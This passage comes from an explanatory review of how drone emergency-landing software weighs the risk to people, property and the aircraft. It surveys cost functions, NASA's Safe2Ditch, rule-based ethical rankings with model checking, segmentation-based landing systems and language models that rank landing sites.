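Here λ is the software's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the site is safe, and R is the distance to the site divided by the sum of the distances to all candidate sites. The urgency, μ, starts at zero and rises as the drone's condition worsens, making distance count for more and confidence for less. The standard value of α is 0.5. The operator can set it higher for a sturdier aircraft, which makes the drone more likely to travel to a good site. The constants a and b are about 0.76 and 0.24.

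For example, a drone might have a doubtful landing site 200 m away (confidence 0.5), a good one 400 m away (confidence 0.9) and three poor ones 800 m away (confidence 0.3). The poor sites are never chosen.

| Situation | Cost of the doubtful site | Cost of the good site | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sites, urgency 0 | 0.174 | 0.043 | Good site |
| All five sites, urgency 1 | 0.086 | 0.102 | Doubtful site |
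| Without the three poor sites, urgency 0 | 0.394 | 0.923 | Doubtful site |

The change between the first two rows is intended. Gomez and la Cour-Harbo argue that when a drone may lose control at any moment, even a doubtful site is safer than crashing on ground it hasn't examined. This is the same concern as the drone falling short of the park. But the last row seems to show a flaw. Removing three sites the drone was never going to use makes it switch from the good site to the doubtful one, because R depends on how many other sites are on the list. Dividing each distance by the drone's remaining range would avoid this.

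They chose a and b by intuition because, they explain, there was no data set of successful and failed emergency landings. They wrote down five pairs of situations that seemed about equally bad to them, such as a 60% safe site and a slightly safer one at the same distance when urgency is high, and fitted the curve to those pairs. They tested the function only in simulation, on randomly generated sites.

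The bigger limitation is that λ does not distinguish danger to people from danger to the drone. One site might have a 10% chance of containing a hidden ditch, and another a 10% chance of containing a playgroup. Both would get a confidence of 0.9, so at equal distances the function would rate them equally. The paper cites la Cour-Harbo's own earlier work on the risk of fatal ground impacts, so leaving people out was presumably deliberate, to keep the function simple enough to run quickly on a drone.

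### NASA's stored sites

Patricia Glaab, an aerospace technologist at NASA's Langley Research Center, had the idea for the crash-landing software Safe2Ditch in 2015. She received just under $10,000 to work on it, according to *NASA's New Tech Could Help Drones Safely Land During Emergencies* (Vanian, 2017). Like today's autopilots, Safe2Ditch relied on a list of sites that people had loaded beforehand, but it considered more than distance when comparing them.

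*Safe2Ditch Steer-to-Clear Development and Flight Testing* (Petty, Glaab and Glaab) describes how the Safe2Ditch software chose a landing site. The software estimated how long the drone could stay in the air and ruled out any site that would take longer to reach. It scored the remaining sites on how close they were, how large they were and how reliably they were clear of people. A large, usually empty field could therefore score higher than a small one nearby. But the check on flight time was pass or fail, so a site the drone could barely reach stayed on the list. Its distance would lower its score, but the score did not account for the people the drone might hit if it fell short.

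*Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) reports 13 test flights in which the software chose the better landing site. The test was easy because the software's list had only two sites, and the team had made one of them much better. The emergencies were also simulated, and a safety pilot started each one with a switch.

In seven of those flights, the team drove a remote-controlled car around the chosen site to stand in for a person. The drone's camera system detected the car within a second or two, but from a cruising height of 120 m the drone took 40 seconds on average to divert to the other site, which may be too long if its battery is failing. The delay apparently occurred because the software had trouble locating the car precisely. The system detected only moving objects, so the team suggested that an audible warning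 might prompt people to move.

A year later, Petty and colleagues tested what the drone would do if the only site in range was occupied by a car. The software divided the site into quarters and aimed for the one opposite the car. It chose the correct quarter in 13 of 19 flights (68%), and the failures again came from errors in locating the car. The test covered only one part of the task and used a drone in working order, so the 96% in the park example looks hard to reach.

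NASA's *Safe2Ditch* page now lists the project as archived, but NASA has continued to work on the wider problem. Ancel (2022) describes an independent onboard monitor that selects from the available emergency responses when risk rises and reports its actions to the remote pilot. Ancel (2024) reports flight tests of a system that assesses risk during flight. Either the software or a pilot carries out the response.

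Regulators also want operators to consider the people below before a drone takes off. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, a group of aviation regulators, wrote guidelines called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). According to *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024), an effective emergency response plan is one way to reduce the risk on the ground under SORA, and software that lands the drone by itself could form part of that plan if national law allows it.

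### What population maps miss

Poissant and colleagues designed their software for LandScan USA, a data set that divides the country into cells 90 m across and estimates the population of each. Only government agencies could use the data set, so the researchers had to invent their map. They made its cells 30 m across because a small drone can't glide across many 90 m cells.

A single number for each cell doesn't show changes during the day. Suppose a school field fills one 90 m cell, with 80 children on it for an hour a day and nobody there otherwise. Landing the same drone there would cause about 0.05 expected deaths during that hour and none for the rest of the day. The average is about 0.002, less than half the figure for the housing area. A drone with only the average would always choose the field over the houses, even during the hour when the field is ten times as dangerous.

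If emergencies happen at random times, always choosing the field would kill fewer people on average than always choosing the houses. But a drone that knew the school's timetable could use the field when it was empty and the houses otherwise, which would reduce the average to about 0.0002.

Census data could be worse, because a census counts people where they live. The field would appear empty all day, and the houses would appear full even when everyone was at work. A timetable wouldn't include an unplanned football match, but a camera that detects people might pick up the players.

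The calculation also wrongly assumes that people are spread evenly within each cell. People stand in queues and sit on benches, so a cell can be nearly empty apart from one crowded corner. Poissant and colleagues kept their landing points 30 m away from the busiest blocks, which helps if the map shows where the crowd is.

### Value choices inside the number

Someone has to decide which harms to count. Engineers don't always distinguish deaths from injuries. Poissant and colleagues call their result "casualties" in one sentence and "fatalities" in the next. The distinction can change which site is chosen. Suppose one landing carries 0.001 expected deaths and 0.02 expected serious injuries, while another carries 0.002 deaths and 0.004 injuries. The first is better if only deaths count, but the second is better if a serious injury counts as more than a sixteenth of a death. The programmer can't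 work out the right weight for an injury from crash data.

Ranking sites by expected deaths also gives one disaster the same weight as many small accidents with the same total deaths. Landing beside a coach station might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing ten people, and landing in a garden a 1 in 80 chance of killing one. The coach station has fewer expected deaths, 0.01 against 0.0125. A designer who wanted to avoid a mass-casualty crash might still choose the garden, though this would cause, on average, about one extra death in every 400 such emergencies. Anyone who refuses to add up deaths, as Taurek does, will object to the whole calculation.

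The same question arises when the software's estimates are uncertain. If the drone's chance of reaching the quiet park is somewhere between 95% and 99%, the middle of that range gives about 0.004 expected deaths, which makes the park a better choice than the houses. The bottom of the range gives about 0.006, which makes the houses better. Which estimate the drone should act on depends on how cautious the designer wants it to be, and more caution about the crowd means more risk for the people in the houses.

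The formula doesn't include property. Safe2Ditch's designers ranked the safety of people first, then property, then the drone, but the score for each site had no separate term for property. A programmer could add property to the formula by putting money and lives on the same scale. If preventing a death were valued at £2 million (an invented figure), avoiding 0.004 expected deaths by choosing the park over the houses would be worth £8,000. If landing in the park would wreck a £10,000 sculpture, while landing on the houses would break only a few tiles, the drone would choose the houses.

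Many people would find that appalling, and it would break the German ethics commission's rule that people come before property. Ranking people strictly above property avoids this problem, but it would also make the drone wreck the sculpture to remove a one in a billion chance of a death, which is far smaller than the errors in any of the estimates above.

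## Ranking harms by rules written in advance

A drone that ranks people strictly above property doesn't need to calculate how much property damage would equal the loss of a life, and its makers can publish the ranking before the first flight. Some companies value that predictability. Jonathan Lovegren, head of autonomy at the air-taxi developer Wisk Aero, told Flying magazine that Wisk's early automated aircraft would follow deterministic rules, and that working out their responses takes a lot of engineering work.

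Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), designed a ranking for an uncrewed aircraft whose normal plans have failed. Dennis and Fisher are computer scientists now at the University of Manchester. Regulators assume that a human pilot will break the rules of the air if that is the only way to save a life. The team wanted software that would do the same, and evidence that it would, for regulators to use when certifying the aircraft.

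### Choosing a plan when the normal ones fail

The part of the software that makes the decisions is called an agent. It stores information about the aircraft and its surroundings (its "beliefs"), a set of goals, and plans that programmers have written for reaching them. Dennis and colleagues assume that these normal plans are ethical and that someone has already checked them against the rules of the air. The ethical policy, a ranked list of harms to avoid, matters only when the normal plans run out:

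1. The agent finds that no plan fits the situation, or that the plan it tried isn't working.
2. It sends its goal and the list of relevant harms to a planner, which is a separate program.
3. The planner returns new plans, each marked with the harms it risks.
4. The agent carries out the plan whose violations are least grave and fewest.
5. If that plan fails too, the agent crosses it off and takes the next best.

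Each harm has a whole-number rank, with higher numbers for worse harms. The policy has a separate list for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left might injure someone while the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air.

Dennis and colleagues let the agent violate any item on the list, but only if the alternatives are worse. Earlier researchers had designed an "ethical governor" for military drones, which vetoes unacceptable plans before the drone can carry them out. But a drone that is running out of power can't wait for a harmless plan, and if a governor vetoed every landing, the drone would fall.

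To compare two plans, the agent starts with the worst rank that either plan involves. The plan that risks fewer harms of that rank is better. If they risk the same number, the agent moves down to the next rank. In symbols, let n(P, r) be the number of harms of rank r that plan P risks, and let r* be the highest rank at which plans P and Q differ. Then

P is more ethical than Q if n(P, r*) < n(Q, r*).

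If the plans don't differ at any rank, they are equally ethical.

### The Fuel Low case

Dennis and colleagues developed three test scenarios with the help of a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the one called Fuel Low, the aircraft gets a fuel warning and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places:

| Landing place | Harms risked | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
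| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure, objects on the ground, breaking the 500-foot low-flying rule, the aircraft itself | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | People, breaking the low-flying rule | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure, breaking the low-flying rule | 4, 2 |

The field with people is the worst option because it alone risks a harm of rank 5. The other two each risk one harm of rank 4, so they are compared at rank 3. The field with power lines risks one harm of that rank and the road risks none, so the aircraft lands on the road.

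The agent doesn't add up the ranks, and if a lorry blocked the road, it would send the aircraft to the power lines. Adding the ranks would give totals of 10, 7 and 6. The road would still come first, but the field with people would come second, so the aircraft would land among the people if the road were blocked.

Fisher gave Flying a simpler example, in which an aircraft with limited control can reach a car park next to a school full of children, a field full of animals, or an empty road. Its priorities are to save human life first, then animal life, then property, so it tries to land on the road. The article adds that a school bus might suddenly appear there. If the planner detected the bus, it would mark the road as a danger to people, and the same priorities would lead the aircraft to land in the field.

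The aircraft's own place in the ranking is less obvious. Dennis and colleagues rank damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property when they introduce their method, but as the least serious harm in their worked cases. A failing drone that could either land on a greenhouse, which would cushion it, or break up on a bare car park might choose the greenhouse under the first ranking and the car park under the second. The second ranking suits an empty drone better, since the greenhouse belongs to someone who didn't choose to fly the drone.

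### What model checking proves

In model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified description of a system can reach, and tests whether a given statement is true in all of them. Dennis and colleagues used it in 2013 on a separate case, in which an unknown aircraft approaches the drone head-on. The drone turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

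- Turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2).
- Return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4).
- Make an emergency landing, which risks hitting an aircraft (4) or objects on the ground (3) and breaks the low-flying rule (2).

The agent turns left, and if that fails, it returns to base. The model checker let each manoeuvre succeed or fail and let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to verify each of four properties. Together, these showed that whenever the agent's plan violated a rule on the list, every plan it had not yet tried violated one at least as serious.

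The four properties cover only part of the ordering rule. An agent that made an emergency landing when it could have returned to base would also satisfy them, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. Dennis's lecture slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describe a broader check that used unnamed plans with every combination of violations. In that check, the agent always selected the least unethical plan.

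In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) also report a check of the emergency landing. They added an empty field, where landing would violate nothing, and varied which of the four sites were available. The aircraft landed on the road only when it couldn't use the empty field. Four sites give 15 combinations with at least one available, so a person could have checked them by hand. Model checking would be more valuable for a policy with dozens of harms, but the 2013 paper doesn't show how well it scales.

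In that paper's third scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left and risk damaging itself (1) and the runway lights (2), turn right and risk damaging itself (1) and hitting a member of staff (3), or carry straight on and risk hitting a crewed aircraft (4). The numbers rank the harms, with 4 the worst, so it turns left. But a misprint in the paper's program code reverses the ranks, with damage to the drone as 4 and hitting the crewed aircraft as 1. An agent that used those numbers would carry straight on. A model checker would find the error if someone wrote down the intended order separately and checked the program against it.

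Verification can't show that the intended order is right, however. Dennis and Fisher also describe checking a robot that followed the three laws of robotics from an Isaac Asimov short story. They chose the laws as a test code "despite their obvious shortcomings", and the verification still succeeded. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building ethical rules into the development of AI, similarly describes the aircraft work only as evidence that an agent can select the most ethical plan available under a specified policy.

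The proof also depends on the information given to the agent. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues say in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), the journal version of the aircraft work, that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner marks a road as empty when a cyclist is on it, the agent can follow its policy perfectly and still hit the cyclist. In the 2013 scenarios the researchers wrote the planner's outputs by hand, so they didn't test whether software could work out which harms each landing place involves.

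### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher argue that if a proof can't show that the ranking is right, it wouldn't be enough for the people affected, including operators, regulators and residents, to debate the order of the harms and approve it. They base this on a problem in their own work.

They had helped build a reasoning program for a smart home that could turn on its lights and tell people to evacuate. It used a version of the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. The programmers valued the lights being on at −1, because this uses resources, and people being safe at +10.

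Then they considered a fire at night. People can't find their way out in the dark, so the lights have to be on for them to reach safety. But the lights being on counted as a bad consequence, and it was now a means to a good one. The doctrine therefore ruled out the whole plan, even though its overall value was +9.

Each rule sounds sensible. Electricity costs something, people's safety is worth much more, and we generally shouldn't do bad things to achieve good ones. Dennis and Fisher hadn't noticed that the model would leave the occupants in a burning house, and they argue that many other people could read it without noticing.

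The developers couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, rather than a step on the way to safety. This would get people out of the house, but the programmers would be adjusting the causes and effects until the doctrine gave the answer they already knew was right, which they can't do when nobody knows the right answer.

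Dennis and Fisher recommend testing the rules on specific scenarios where people agree on what should happen. For example, the house should evacuate its occupants in any fire, day or night, and a drone should never land on people when it can reach an empty field. These tests would catch the worst mistakes, as long as somebody thinks of the right scenarios. They don't help with the choice between a footpath and an air taxi full of passengers, because people disagree about it.

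### When programmed theories disagree

The doctrine of double effect causes similar trouble in *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018). The paper, from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, turns three moral theories into formal models and applies them to an invented case with a military drone. A missile is heading for a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can either shield the civilians by flying into the missile's path, which would destroy the drone, or continue its mission and destroy the missile launcher, which threatens an ammunition factory.

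| Theory as modelled | Shield the civilians | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Utilitarian, without that ranking | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Deontological (judges the act itself, not its results) | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how harms and benefits are matched |

The double-effect model forbids the drone from shielding the civilians because its own destruction would be the means of saving them. It would also forbid a civil drone from flying into a wall if that were the only way to avoid hitting a bus queue. Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to be sacrificed when a human life is in danger.

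This seems to be the same mistake as in the smart home. Both programs applied the doctrine of double effect not only to harming people but also to ordinary losses, such as a broken drone or an electricity bill, which we routinely accept as a means to an end. If the doctrine had covered only harm to people, the drone could have shielded the civilians and the house could have turned on its lights.

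The model's verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how it tests proportionality. Bonnemains and colleagues assumed that harming the civilians was proportionate to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone. The decision therefore passes if each harm needs only one benefit important enough to justify it, but fails if every benefit must be that important. Few people asked to approve "the doctrine of double effect" would realise that they were also choosing between these two tests.

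The disagreement in the table partly reflects how the researchers modelled the theories. The deontological model approves both decisions only because the researchers classified both as good, and another deontologist might have called abandoning the civilians bad. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that the models rest on their own interpretations and that there is no consensus about how to apply such theories. They conclude that one theory isn't enough and that a machine should consider several. The machine would then need a way to settle disagreements between the theories, and the researchers mention voting and game theory only as possibilities for later work.

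### Two people or two hundred

Dennis and colleagues' method records whether a plan risks a harm, but not how likely the harm is or how many people it would affect. They write that they consider "only that it is violated". If nothing else differs, a plan to land in a field with 2 people therefore ties with a plan to land in a field with 200, and the agent might choose either. Foot's pilot steers from a more to a less inhabited area, which this policy can't do.

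The ordering rule can even make the drone land among more people. Suppose the field with 2 people also has a garden shed in it. Landing there involves harms ranked 5, 3 and 2, while landing in the field with 200 people involves only harms ranked 5 and 2. The plans tie at rank 5, but the shed makes the first plan worse at rank 3, so the drone lands among the 200 people.

Ignoring probability also causes problems. Suppose landing at one site has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person, and landing at the other is certain to cut a hospital's power line. The policy sends the drone to the second site because it ranks any danger to people above any damage to infrastructure. In a million such emergencies, drones would cut a million power lines to save, on average, one person from being hit.

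Cutting a hospital's power could also endanger people. If the planner marked the power line as a danger to people, the sites would tie at rank 5, and the planner would choose the other site because landing there would do less damage to infrastructure. That choice seems right, but reaching it depends on how far the planner follows the consequences of a landing. Even then, the policy would treat the one-in-a-million chance and the danger to the patients as equally bad.

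If a planner marked every conceivable danger, every site near a town would get rank 5, because someone could always step onto an empty road. The ranking would then do little to distinguish between those sites, so the designers need a cut-off below which the planner ignores a risk. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem for moral rules in general. They say that forbidding an act whenever it has any chance of breaking a rule would be too restrictive, but that the right limit is open to debate. If the limit rises with the benefits of the act, the rule may become an elaborate way of weighing harms against benefits, which is what it was supposed to avoid.

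With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, a site with a 1 in 900 chance of hitting someone counts as dangerous to people, but a site with a 1 in 1,100 chance does not. The drone would cut the hospital's power line to reduce the chance of hitting someone from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,100. It would also treat a 1 in 1,100 chance the same as a 1 in a billion chance.

The result also depends on how many kinds of harm the list includes. In their 2024 description of the landing case, Dennis and Fisher list only harm to people, animals, the aircraft and property. The road and the field with power lines then tie, because each violates only the property rule. The road wins in the original version because the longer list counts infrastructure and other objects on the ground as separate harms. A designer could presumably change the result in other cases by splitting one harm into two. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit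 Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a 2018 survey of programs that reason about ethics, Dennis and Fisher admit that researchers don't yet understand what makes a suitable item for such a list, or how far each item needs a note of its severity and uncertainty.

### Adding probabilities and numbers

The simplest fix is to keep the ranking's order but replace the marks with estimates. The drone would first compare the expected casualties at each site, then the expected harm to animals, then the damage to property. It would now choose the field with 2 people over the field with 200. But two estimates of casualties are almost never exactly equal, so property damage would hardly ever affect the choice. The drone would wreck the sculpture and still cut the hospital's power line.

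The designers could tell the drone to ignore small differences in expected deaths, but that can make its preferences go round in a circle. In this invented example, the drone treats any difference below 0.001 as a tie and then chooses the site with less damage to property:

| Site | Expected deaths | Damage to property |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | £30,000 |
| B | 0.0018 | £20,000 |
| C | 0.0026 | £10,000 |

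A and B are close enough to tie on deaths, so B is better because it costs less. C is better than B for the same reason. But the estimated deaths for A and C differ by 0.0016, which is too much to ignore, so A is better than C. Whichever site the drone picks, the rule ranks another one higher. Sorting the estimates into fixed bands would prevent this, but two nearly identical sites on either side of a boundary would be treated very differently, as they were with the cut-off.

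Kolker and colleagues take a different approach, based on a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. You imagine looking back on your decision from each of its possible outcomes, and ask whether you could still defend it. Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. You should toss the coin, because even if you lose and get nothing, you can still say that the chance was worth taking. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you gave up a good chance of something much better.

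In the computer version, an outcome counts against a choice if it violates a principle and another choice both could have avoided the violation and was less likely to violate that principle. The software adds up the probabilities of each choice's counted outcomes and picks the choice with the lowest total.

This procedure gives a sensible answer in the case of the hospital's power line if the principles "don't hit people" and "don't cut power lines" have equal weight. Landing by the power line is certain to cut it, so that site's total is 1. The chance of hitting a person at the other site is one in a million, so its total is one in a million and the drone lands there. But if that chance were 40%, the total would be 0.4, which is still less than 1, and the drone would still land there. The total reflects how likely the drone is to do something indefensible, but not how bad it would be.

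Ranking people above power lines should prevent this, and the method allows one principle to take precedence over another. Kolker and colleagues also describe classes of outcome, where anything in a higher class matters immeasurably more than anything in a lower one. But if deaths are in a higher class than damage, a remote chance of a death could again outweigh a power cut that is certain to happen.

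Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the method to sequences of decisions. Their software can combine several moral theories, and the people who have to approve the system can rank those theories or leave some equal. They criticise earlier ranking methods, including Dennis and colleagues', for assuming that the result of each action is known in advance. They also object to putting every harm on a single scale, because if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, then ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which many people would not accept. The researchers tested their method on the question of whether a diabetic may steal a neighbour's insulin to stay alive, so it is unclear how well it would work when an aircraft is falling and the software has only seconds to decide.

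Any of these repairs makes the policy harder to understand. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher warn that techniques for optimising several goals at once tend to make decisions harder to understand and verify. The main attraction of written rules was that they made both easy. A resident can quickly understand "people before property", but probably not a procedure that compares every pair of possible outcomes.

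Verification can also work with probabilities. Dennis's slides mention a related project in which a robot had to keep a person from falling into a hole. The researchers used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance that the person would fall in anyway. Designers could use a similar check to calculate how often a drone's policy would lead it to hit someone, provided they had realistic probabilities for what is on the ground.

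## Learned systems that find a place to land

A drone needs information about the ground below before it can calculate expected casualties or rank harms. A camera can supply this information, but nobody can write a rule that recognises every person in every picture, because people crouch, carry umbrellas and lie in the shade. Engineers therefore use learned systems to interpret the images.

### From camera image to landing site

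Most of these systems first label every pixel of the image as grass, road, roof, person and so on, a step called semantic segmentation. They then look for a large enough patch of suitable ground and check it again as the drone descends.

Gross, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLand*, tested a complete system of this kind outdoors on a real drone, which few teams have done. Apart from its usual navigation equipment, the drone needs only a downward-facing camera and a height sensor. The system works like this:

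1. A model trained on seven collections of aerial photographs assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes.
2. The software projects the labels onto a map of the ground, measured in metres.
3. It combines the labels from successive images to reduce mistakes. It treats people more cautiously: one sighting marks a spot as occupied, and the mark stays until a later image shows something else there.
4. It keeps only the kinds of ground that the designers have listed as safe, and chooses the point farthest from the edge of a patch, as long as the edge is at least 3 m away.
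5. The drone descends towards that point and keeps checking it. If someone is in the way during the last few metres, it waits five seconds and then, if they haven't moved, climbs to look for somewhere else. At 2 m it stops checking and lands.

The team made 60 flights over industrial, urban and rural ground, from heights of 25 to 100 m, with up to three people deliberately getting in the way. The drone landed in 57 flights and aborted safely in the other three, after the landing computer and the flight controller briefly lost contact. It detected every person who entered the landing zone. Twice it detected a person who wasn't there, which only delayed the landing. It reacted in under a second on average, much faster than the team's baseline, NASA's Safe2Ditch.

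This is good evidence that the approach works outdoors, but it doesn't show that the system will never miss a person. Even if someone had walked into the landing zone on all 60 flights, a system that misses one person in twenty would have about a 5% chance of missing no one. On test photographs, the area that both the model and the human labellers marked as people was 70% of the area that either of them marked. For bicycles, it was under 2%. The drone was also in working order, so it could wait or climb, whereas one with a failing battery may get only one attempt to land.

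Other recent tests with real drones cover less of the task. The system in *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) gathers evidence over many images before it picks a site, but its real-world experiments took place in a laboratory. In *Ask to Land* (2026), a drone landed on a target in at least 90% of trials, but a person had named the target, so the drone didn't have to choose one.

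### Flagging labels that may be wrong

A segmentation model labels every pixel, even in a picture unlike anything in its training data. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) reports this problem in the design of an emergency system for a 7 kg drone that carries defibrillators across a city. The segmentation model used there, trained on 300 drone images, did reasonably well on a similar image but clearly failed on one taken at sunset from a different height.

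Their solution was a monitor, a second program that checks each proposed landing zone before the drone commits to it. The monitor runs the model ten times on the same part of the image, each time with a random selection of its internal connections switched off. If the model is sure of a label, the answers should barely change. For each pixel, the monitor takes the average road score, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, and accepts the pixel as "not road" only if

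μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

The limit is one eighth because the model has eight classes, so a random guess would give each class that score. Suppose two pixels both have an average road score of 0.05, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.04. Adding three standard deviations to the average gives 0.08 for the first pixel and 0.17 for the second, so only the first passes.

If the monitor rejects the zone, the drone tries another if there is time and otherwise ends the flight. The check took just under 5 seconds for a small part of the image and over a minute for the whole image, so the monitor checks only the proposed zone.

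This method can miss errors because it detects only the model's uncertainty. If the model labels a road pixel as grass ten times out of ten, the monitor accepts it. Guerin and his colleagues found that the monitor flagged much of the road that the model had missed at sunset, but they admitted that it missed many regions containing roads. They showed results for only two images and gave no error rates.

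Researchers have since developed other monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes some that compare the outputs of several models and others that look for inconsistencies, such as an object that disappears and reappears between images. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate its own errors accurately and adapted a method from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs. But both papers deal with landing on runways, which are large and have a known shape and location, so their results don't show how often a monitor would detect that a model had labelled a child as grass.

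### Asking a language model where to land

Even perfect labels give the drone little information about what will happen next. An empty road may have a lorry on it by the time the drone arrives. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried to add some common sense by using large language models that accept images as well as text.

In the simulation, conventional software finds flat areas in the camera image and crops out up to five of them. The language model ranks these pictures, and the drone flies to a point above the best one. The model then examines a close-up and confirms or rejects the landing. If it rejects the site, the process starts again. After ten rounds, the drone has to land anyway.

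The researchers began with two easy scenes, each with one clear roof and one cluttered roof. GPT-5, the largest of the three OpenAI models they tested, landed safely every time. The smallest, GPT-5 nano, chose the clear roof in only 20% of trials in one of the scenes. Fog and rain made little difference to GPT-5, but another model, Mistral Large 3, landed safely in at most half of its runs in the rain.

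In a harder test, GPT-5 started from 20 places around a simulated city with moving cars and pedestrians. It landed safely 15 times (75%), always on an open roof. Twice it landed on a roof crowded with ventilation equipment, and twice on a highway. In the remaining run it used up all ten rounds, the last because it mistook pipes on a clear roof for birds.

Ortiz and colleagues also compared the language model with two vision programs. One traced roof outlines very accurately but couldn't tell a safe surface from an active highway. The other recognised flat ground, people and obstacles, but couldn't predict that traffic would return to an empty road. That criticism is fair, though GPT-5 itself landed on two highways. The vision programs didn't attempt the 20 city landings, so the study doesn't show that a language model would land more safely than a simpler system.

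The delay is a serious problem. GPT-5 took about 26 seconds to answer, which Ortiz and colleagues consider reasonable, but each round needs two answers, and safe landings took 2.2 rounds on average. At that speed, the drone would wait nearly two minutes for answers. A drone gliding down from 120 m at 2 m/s would reach the ground in one minute. The fastest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered in under 4 seconds and would need about 17 seconds for the same number of rounds.

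A small model on the drone would avoid the network delay and keep working without a connection. In a simulation described in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026), such a system kept a drone farther from pedestrians and vehicles by lengthening its route from 54.5 to 68.7 m. Real flights are harder. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) reports that an onboard model succeeded in 48% of 100 outdoor flights where it had to follow written directions to landmarks but didn't have to find a landing site.

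### Thursday, 9 a.m., with a football match nearby

Some dangers don't show in any image of the ground. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines aerial or satellite images with information about the place and time.

A segmentation model first removes obviously unsuitable ground. A language model then inspects each remaining site for hazards such as vehicles or rubble. Finally, a language model ranks the sites and gives a reason for each choice. It bases the ranking on the images, a list of nearby places (schools, petrol stations, power lines), the time, the weather, any public events, and rules based on SORA, the regulators' risk guidelines.

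In one of the sample queries, the model has to sort candidate landing sites into "suitable", "unsuitable" and "others", and must avoid scenic areas on weekends and holidays. The sites include a metro company's vehicle depot, a scenic area and some farmland. It is 9 a.m. on a Thursday, and there is a football match nearby.

The weekend rule doesn't exclude the scenic area on a Thursday, but spectators might be walking or parking there. The depot probably has staff and moving trains at that hour. A football crowd is unlikely to spread into the fields, although someone may be working there. A sensible answer might be that the farmland is suitable, the depot is unsuitable, and the scenic area belongs with the others. On a Sunday, the written rule would count against the scenic area, and the depot might be quieter. The query doesn't include the exact location of the match, which could also change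 the answer.

The researchers wrote 200 queries like this, half using aerial images of Potsdam in Germany and half using satellite images of Nanjing in China. Each query offers four sites, from which human annotators had picked the best and the worst. The system's answer counts as right if it calls the best site suitable and the worst unsuitable, and as wrong if it reverses either judgment.

| Method | Right, Potsdam / Nanjing | False, Potsdam / Nanjing |
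|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68% / 67% | 11% / 8% |
| Without the list of nearby places | 40% / 44% | 28% / 27% |

Knowing what is nearby clearly helps. Sorting the sites at random would be right 11% of the time. Hua and colleagues give its false rate as 33%, but by their definition it should be 56%, so the full system beats chance by more than they claim.

Most of the false answers involved subtle clues about time or context. One query described a square as "empty at 5 a.m.", but the model didn't give this enough weight. Without 80 of these difficult queries, the false rate falls to 5%, which the researchers describe as high reliability under typical conditions. But those 80 queries make up two-fifths of the test, and the language model was mainly supposed to add reasoning about time and context.

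Somebody also has to tell the system about the match, because the images of the ground may be months old. Like Ortiz and colleagues' system, it may be too slow in an emergency. Hua and colleagues suggest preparing a map of landing risks in advance, so that the drone would have less to compute in flight.

### Where the moral choices are

None of these systems has a part called "ethics", but people made moral choices at several points in building them.

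Some choices about what to protect are made in the labels. Gross and colleagues listed grass and gravel as safe in their outdoor tests. For the Potsdam images, Hua and colleagues' first filter instead accepts paved ground and a catch-all "background" class. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026), which concerns routine landings, contrasts "navigable pavement" with "hazardous vegetation". Landing on grass keeps the drone away from drivers, though pavement may damage it less.

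Guerin and his colleagues ranked a crash involving moving vehicles as the most serious outcome, worse than hitting a pedestrian, because a road accident can kill several people and a parachute doesn't prevent that. They concluded that the drone should avoid busy roads "at all costs". But their training images had no separate label for busy roads, so the software avoids all roads equally. A drone with a parachute might come down among people in a park to avoid a quiet lane at midnight.

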